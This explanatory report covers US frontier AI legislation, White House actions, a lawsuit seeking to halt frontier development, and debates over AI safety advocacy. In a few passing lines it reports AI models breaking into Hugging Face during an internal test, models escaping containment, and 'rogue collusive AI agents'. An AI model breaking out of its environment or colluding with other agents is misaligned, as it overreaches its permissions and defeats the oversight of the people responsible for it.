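On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

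If an outside evaluator concluded that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, SAFE would let the commerce secretary block its release. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model and make its own detailed case. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

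The evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The government could not raise the standard later, and neither could the states, because the draft overrides laws aimed at frontier AI such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Hashim credits the draft with better rules than FRONTIER's on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more about rules the government might enforce against it than about a lack of rules for everyone. Commerce had forced the company to withdraw two models that summer, so that worry had some basis. After the leak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

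| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | None |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators that certify themselves |
| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve each model | Government sets standards and can block a model | Government can ask a court to block a model |
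| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Lose force if they target frontier AI |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved closer to the stricter bills. On November 30, he proposed independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators with "employee-like access", and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the superintelligence ban, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

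### The White House

The executive branch has done more to frontier developers than Congress has. Trump backed out of signing an AI order in May but signed one on June 2. The order asked companies for early access to new models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that this access is up to 30 days before release and that the order states it creates no licensing requirement.

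Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Anthropic could offer them again from July 1. The government also got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Companies therefore have good reason to treat the voluntary reviews as compulsory, which is why Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect make the administration's current approach official. MONITOR would at least base approval on a statute, whereas export controls were never meant for deciding which models Americans may use.

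This is the clearest case in which a government changed how a company released its best models, and populist anger had little to do with it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) identifies the turning point as Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, an earlier model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed the security risks of AI and tried to override state safety laws. Trump did less than Bannon and his allies had asked for in May, when they called for government approval before release.

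In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. It is mostly about having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

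Administration officials met the companies on December 3 and set deadlines for them to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement at length, adds that the companies must also publish a plan for technical controls to keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. These steps could improve testing if the companies follow through. But the accord relies on what Trump calls "self-policing", and the companies choose their own auditors, so Bullock's worry about undemanding audits applies here too.

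Trump's public statements are compatible with a wide range of AI policies. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Both statements could hold if he accepts safeguards that companies agree to and rejects those that Congress imposes.

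### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings. AP notes that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Musk said AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

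People usually bring such claims over misleading advertisements or hidden fees. The plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that building a product can be an unfair practice because its makers say it might end in disaster. Even a sympathetic judge may think lawmakers should make a decision about a whole industry. But the suit is the only route to a halt that doesn't need Trump's signature, and if it survives the early motions, the companies may have to hand over internal documents. Anthropic's October draft, written before the suit, would have barred state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

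### What moved the sponsors

Most sponsors of frontier bills justify them by citing what AI models did and what experts said. Schiff cites warnings from researchers and executives and the loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Beyer cites recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs adds that Americans are rightly concerned about AI, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions neither data centers nor electricity bills. The Office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat, presents a bill to monitor AI self-improvement as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies.

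A few sponsors also cite voters. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement, then mentions the hack of Hugging Face. Moran has since argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards, and Trahan wrote that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters want.

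Press releases are weak evidence of motive, since politicians would rather cite experts than admit they fear losing an election. The timing of the proposals is more useful. Opposition to local data centers jumped in the winter and spring of 2025–26, yet on September 4, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described lawmakers as preoccupied with other issues. The frontier proposals follow the security scares more closely. Trahan and Obernolte's draft came two months after the Mythos announcement, and the Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, although its sponsors had probably written much of it by then. SAFE and MONITOR came after both the September alarm and the November election, so we can't tell from their timing which of the two prompted them.

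The backlash had more influence on how the bills treat state laws. Unions and consumer groups were among the loudest critics of the freeze in the June draft. On September 16, a coalition sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. All three bills now have such a minimum, but FRONTIER lacks the binding standards.

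The election is another possible explanation. Once Democrats had won the House, Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to pass a bill there, and Republicans were the ones who wanted federal law to override state laws. Still, in the letter, groups that mainly care about children, families and consumers explicitly asked for frontier safety rules, which hardly any of the data center campaigns did.

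The best-known populists have frontier bills of their own. Josh Hawley introduced his bill for federal testing in September 2025, before Mythos and the Hugging Face breach. Bernie Sanders and Casar are pressing for their proposed ban on superintelligence, and Sanders said in early December that AI development should count as a national emergency. Pramila Jayapal, a progressive from Seattle, wants to combine federal charters and safety testing with a breakup that would make Amazon, for example, choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*.

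### The path to a law in 2027

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its current term ends on January 3, 2027. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the act might not have applied to it.

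In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A frontier bill that Trump is willing to sign would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if everyone voted, a bill he opposes would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

Some Republicans are interested in AI safety. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which Moran co-chairs. Ted Cruz, who led the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws, said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

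Many Republicans will probably insist on preemption in return for supporting federal safety rules. The White House asked for it in its March framework, and AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on it. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that keeps states from going further than the federal rules. But not every Republican wants preemption. Maloy praised SAFE because it "leaves room for Utah and other states", and concern for states' powers also helped defeat the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws.

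Democrats could try to win Trump over by adding measures he has already requested. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests aligning their proposals with the March framework, which also covers child safety, electricity costs and copyright. Democrats now have less to offer than they did in the spring, because the permitting law Trump signed on December 3 already addresses data centers' electricity costs. They could also attach frontier rules to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, which lawmakers were hoping to use this year to limit chip exports. Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defense bill in January 2021, but that bill had large majorities in both parties, and a fight over frontier rules could cause a future defense bill to lose that support.

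The Democrats will also have to settle who writes the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one, Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Cruz said taking the subject away from his committee "makes no sense". The House Energy and Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act. Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the committee and wants a national data center moratorium, may decide whether rules for AI models and complaints about data centers go into one bill or two.

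Outside groups will push for more than any of the three bills offers. In early December, an organization called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign has a budget of at least $1 million and is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

If Congress passes nothing or Trump vetoes what it passes, the states will keep writing the rules. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier laws, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

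## Should AI safety advocates join the backlash?

Irreplaceable's campaign is part of a change of strategy among people who fear an AI catastrophe. For years, AI safety researchers, think tanks and donors mostly talked privately with officials and company executives. Some worried that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. By 2026, many had concluded that the quiet approach was failing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, wrote a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at their offices, Transformer reports.

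Few people share AI safety advocates' main worry, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* concludes that the advocates need allies if they want a mass movement. The backlash has the popular support they lack, but people who agree about the danger are divided over whether to join it.

### The case for joining

Alex McCoy leads outreach to the left for Humans First, the group behind the May letter to Trump that Steve Bannon signed. He told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and political influence by being persuasive, so they need allies who can make politicians lose votes. Congress will pass something on AI sooner or later, and the groups that are organized when it does will shape it.

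McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers "symptoms" of a deeper problem, a small set of billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account. In his view, a mother who is angry about a companion chatbot and a researcher who fears loss of control therefore have the same opponent. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly proposes a coalition of people who oppose concentrated power for different reasons. Safety advocates would build it by going to town halls, unions and churches.

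John Sherman, who briefly worked for the Center for AI Safety, cares mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners "have to take side roads" to get there. He describes an Ohio family whose father dislikes the new AI policies at his office and whose daughter wants to leave college for construction work, while a data center is going up behind the school. Sherman wants people like them to talk to their neighbors about AI. Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, which trains video creators to explain AI safety. He says most people react to the field by asking "Who are you guys?", but that ordinary parents understand the danger once someone explains it plainly.

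Protest turnout gives this argument some support. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London against the dangers of AI, which PauseAI UK calls the largest protest on that subject alone. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that around the same time more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. Signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march, though, so the two numbers don't measure the same commitment.

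An experiment described in the same essay is better evidence. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also recommend campaigning on harms that people can already see, and expect this to prepare the way for regulation.

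The experiment shows which harms move people to act, but not whether someone who signs a petition about pollution will later demand tests of frontier models. Sherman and Singh's argument depends on that second step, which *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* acknowledges is unproven. It also notes that nobody has run a representative study of this kind in the United States, although Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included plans for an American version.

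### Leicht's objections

In September 2025, Anton Leicht made the fullest case against joining the backlash in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He wants frontier safety rules but thinks a popular movement would make good ones less likely.

One of Leicht's reasons is that movements need a simple demand and find it hard to change that demand later, because supporters tend to see a new one as a betrayal. But useful safety policy changes with the technology. Leicht gives the example of rules that apply above 10²⁵ computing operations, and says a movement built around that number would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. A year later, Sanders put the same threshold in his superintelligence bill. The bill allows yearly adjustments, which partly answers the objection, but a supporter who had marched for the original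 figure might still see any increase as a betrayal.

Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could measure progress by counting deaths. AI safety advocates can't do this because the disasters they hope to prevent have not happened. Leicht expects that a movement without a way to measure progress would drift toward its members' existing motives, such as concern about inequality or the environment, or dislike of technology companies, and drop catastrophic risk from its agenda.

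Some potential allies are wary of the AI safety cause. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) urges organizers to campaign against corporate wealth and power, and to stop letting AI companies turn elections into "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argues in *The Siren Song of AI Safety* that people who care about present harms should reject the "AI safety" label altogether. He fears that it leads to a bureaucracy of audits that leaves the companies' data collection unchallenged.

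Leicht also worries that paying for opposition to AI would discredit it. He thinks the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had paid to build that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed every phone call as manufactured. A politician who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the wider public mood they seem to represent, and loses interest on learning that someone recruited them.

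The vote itself is some evidence against this argument, because the Future of Life Institute and other safety groups helped organize against the ban and senators still listened. The public's opposition also seems to have been real. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports three polls from June, September and November 2025, covering 4,000 voters in all, in which supporters of both parties opposed overriding state AI laws. That institute campaigned against the ban, so its questions may have favored that answer, but the result fits the other polls on regulation.

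Officials listen to safety researchers because they seem careful and well informed. Leicht's remaining worry is that opponents will blame these researchers for a movement's worst moments. The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home seven months later was a test of this, because the suspect had posted on PauseAI's server. No expert group seems to have lost access to officials as a result, and government interest in frontier risk grew that spring and summer. A more serious attack could have a different effect.

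Leicht would rather have many small organizations, each speaking for a particular group on an issue its members know. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Others might represent artists on copyright or workers on automation. Such groups could help in particular fights without anyone having to agree on a general theory of AI.

### The replies to Leicht

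McCoy calls Leicht's position "anti-politics" and says Congress will write its AI laws without safety advocates if they stay out of the backlash. Transformer adds that advocates have little to lose, because extinction already ranked last among the public's worries about AI in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. With their concern ranked last, they might need a coalition to be heard at all.

The two most relevant cases point in opposite directions. In 2025, Senator Blackburn accepted a deal that would have suspended frontier safety laws, then dropped it over concerns about children and musicians. That is the outcome Leicht fears, even though the suspension failed. In September 2026, however, Sanders left wages and electricity costs out of his superintelligence bill, so a populist can focus legislation on catastrophic risk. He did so after a month of alarming news about AI systems, and no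 Republican has sponsored the bill.

By 2026 Leicht had also objected, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, that a broad coalition for a pause would disagree about what to pause. Workers who fear for their jobs want AI out of offices. A company could satisfy them by selling less AI while still training and using stronger models internally, and many of the worst scenarios begin with internal use. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

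He also doubted that safety advocates needed a wave of public concern, because senior officials were already worried. The government's restriction of two Anthropic frontier models in June, without much pressure from voters, supports this. But according to ChinaTalk, he also criticized the system that followed. It is designed around hacking, where early access to a model lets defenders repair their software before everyone else gets the model. Early access helps much less against a model that can design new pathogens, because nobody can make vaccines for all of them in advance. Frightened officials can also produce rules that don't fit the risks, and a president can cancel those rules more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

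### Masley on moratoria and bad statistics

Andy Masley objects to one part of the backlash, the campaign against data centers. He says he is very unsure, but he thinks it is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, partly because he believes most opponents are angry about the buildings and not about AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) disputes that belief.

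Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants strict rules on frontier models and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects voters would call the second one tougher on AI. A governor who signs a data center moratorium can claim to have dealt with the issue, and anyone who then proposes rules for the models will seem to be asking for an unnecessary second AI bill. If a state's ban delays AI progress by only a few hours, public attention has gone to a largely symbolic measure.

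Masley also argues that local bans would make frontier training harder to supervise if they scattered it across smaller buildings or pushed it abroad. Training now happens on a few enormous campuses, so it is fairly easy to see who is doing it. He says he would be wrong if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict controls on chip exports, a policy he thinks might be reasonable.

His other argument is about honesty. Safety advocates already ask people to believe the startling claim that AI could become powerful enough to endanger everyone. If they also repeated false figures about water, a listener who caught the mistake would have good reason to doubt the rest. Masley adds that inflated claims about waste often go with a belief that AI is useless, and people who believe that won't worry about it taking over. He knows of no safety group that spreads such figures, so he is warning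 about what joining the backlash might lead to.

Campaigners can follow Sherman's plan without false statistics, because they have accurate complaints about, for example, xAI's turbines in Memphis and the rising cost of PJM's auctions. The harder problem is that coalition partners choose their own arguments. Environmental harm was the most effective subject in Social Change Lab's experiment, but misleading numbers are also most common on that subject, so an honest campaigner will often have to choose between correcting an ally and keeping quiet.

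Groups can also march together without adopting each other's claims. PauseAI organized the London march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Critics of the safety field have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

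The extinction stories raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

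*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from wider evidence. Attention to immediate problems did not fall as discussion of extinction grew, and in some cases it rose.

These studies weaken the old complaint about the safety field, but Leicht fears the opposite problem, that everyday harms will crowd out extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years in the Seismic Foundation's surveys. Everyday complaints were multiplying during that time, so crowding out could explain the drop, but people may also have grown used to chatbots. The surveys were also done before the alarm of September 2026.

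Hoes and Gilardi's results also come from people reading a few headlines, so they may not apply to a legislature. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if people can worry about two issues at once, a committee may struggle to finish two bills in a month. In September 2026 the House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs, while no frontier AI bill reached the floor.

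### Does one AI law reduce demand for the next?

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on Masley's "second AI bill" problem. The closest evidence about AI is a 2023 German survey, in which Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*) found that support for legal requirements on AI was strongly associated with people's politics and with whether they thought existing policy was adequate. If a moratorium convinced voters that the government had AI under control, their support for further rules might fall. But the survey only shows which opinions go together, and it didn't measure how a new law changes them.

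Experiments on climate policy have had mixed results. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax after learning about a plan to enroll households in green electricity by default, which would do far less. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the plan would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) found that reading about a technology for cooling the planet did not make Americans meaningfully less willing to cut emissions.

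A weak policy can therefore reduce support for a strong one, at least when people think it might solve the same problem. This would apply to a data center moratorium presented as protection from dangerous AI, but less to one presented as a way to make electricity cheaper. The carbon tax result also suggests that it could help to tell people plainly how little a local ban affects frontier models.

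State legislatures have so far shown little sign of stopping after one AI law. In its 2025 session, California passed both SB 53, its frontier law, and SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and paused large data centers the following July. Illinois passed a frontier law almost unanimously in July 2026, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits. However, none of these states passed a moratorium before considering frontier rules, which is the order that worries Masley. Maine and Texas will be better tests. Neither has a frontier law yet, and a pollster could already ask Texans whether the pause on data centers has made them less interested in one.

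### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Both sides of the dispute fear polarization, because a frontier law would need votes from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how state lawmakers dealt with AI between 2019 and 2022. The researchers surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states, about 2% of those they contacted, and followed bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found wide agreement between the parties at first. AI was new, so neither party had a fixed position, and lawmakers trusted academic experts.

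That agreement shrank because AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, lobbying became better organized, and lawmakers moved from mild measures to stricter ones. Jacobson and colleagues describe "subsystem shopping", in which supporters of early bills placed AI under whichever subject would cause the least conflict.

Their account suggests that some parts of the backlash are safer to join than others. Child protection has support in both parties, but a safety campaign that merges with causes that lack it, such as environmental regulation and taxes on business, is likely to become associated with one party.

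Polls suggest a growing partisan gap in concern about AI. The two parties' supporters were about equally worried in mid-2025, and Democrats were clearly more worried by the autumn of 2026, though the pollsters had asked different questions. AP-NORC repeated a question about AI's effect on the environment and found that Democrats accounted for much of the rise in concern, as one would expect from Jacobson and colleagues' account.

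The parties differ more in how much they worry about AI than in the direction of policy they favor. After the 2025 Senate vote, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that supporters of both parties favored regulating AI. In Congress, the parties have voted together to protect state laws and, in the House, to limit data centers' effect on electricity bills. They are further apart on the strictest frontier proposals, since neither the MONITOR Act nor the superintelligence ban has a Republican sponsor.

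Joining the backlash is probably not the only cause of the partisan split over AI. A Republican president sided with the AI companies for most of the period, which gave his supporters a reason to worry less and Democrats a reason to worry more. Humans First tries to limit the split by organizing the left and the right separately. Safety advocates' own choices can still make things worse. Understanding AI points out that Sanders had endorsed Nida Allam, the primary challenger whom Brad Carson's super PAC helped Valerie Foushee defeat. Six months later, Sanders introduced the strictest frontier bill in Congress.

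### What the nuclear freeze movement won

Irreplaceable has chosen the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as its precedent. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple enough for a petition. In June 1982, as many as a million people marched for disarmament in New York, and that autumn freeze resolutions passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them. These votes were advisory, like nine of the data center measures in 2026.

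In May 1983, the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Later that month, it also approved funding for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, with votes from some members who had just supported the freeze. The Senate rejected its own version of the resolution that autumn. This is very close to what Masley fears, since politicians could satisfy the movement with a popular gesture and still keep the weapon.

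The political scientist David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), describes how politicians took up the nuclear freeze in a diluted form while the movement faded. Lobbying by peace groups helped persuade Congress in 1985 to cap MX missiles at 50 and stop tests of an anti-satellite weapon against targets in space. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for pushing Reagan toward the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, while others give more credit to Gorbachev. On either account, the movement never won the freeze, and its gains came through narrower measures that specialists had worked out.

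### What campaigns against social media companies won

Campaigns against social media companies have won laws broader than the complaints that prompted them. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017 after Instagram showed her a stream of material about self-harm. Her father campaigned for years, and a coroner found in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that the finding moved the debate from bad posts to how companies design their products. In 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than self-harm and lets the regulator, Ofcom, update its codes without a new law. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots.

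Users avoid the act's age checks with simple software, and more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it. Parliament refused, probably because parents in every party wanted the protection. In the United States, similar anger has produced no comparable federal law, and the Kids Online Safety Act is still stalled in Congress.

California's privacy law came about differently. After the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used data from millions of Facebook profiles, campaigners qualified a strict privacy measure for the 2018 ballot. Within a week, legislators passed a milder law to keep the measure off the ballot. Voters strengthened the law two years later, and about 20 states have since passed laws modeled on it.

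Both campaigns gave government lasting powers over the companies' products, and officials or voters could later widen those powers. Rules on companion chatbots could grow the same way, because a regulator that can inspect a chatbot for its effect on children already has some of the staff and legal powers it would need to inspect a frontier model. A data center moratorium offers less to build on, because the agencies that enforce it know about water, noise and electricity, and the moratorium ends when they finish their study.
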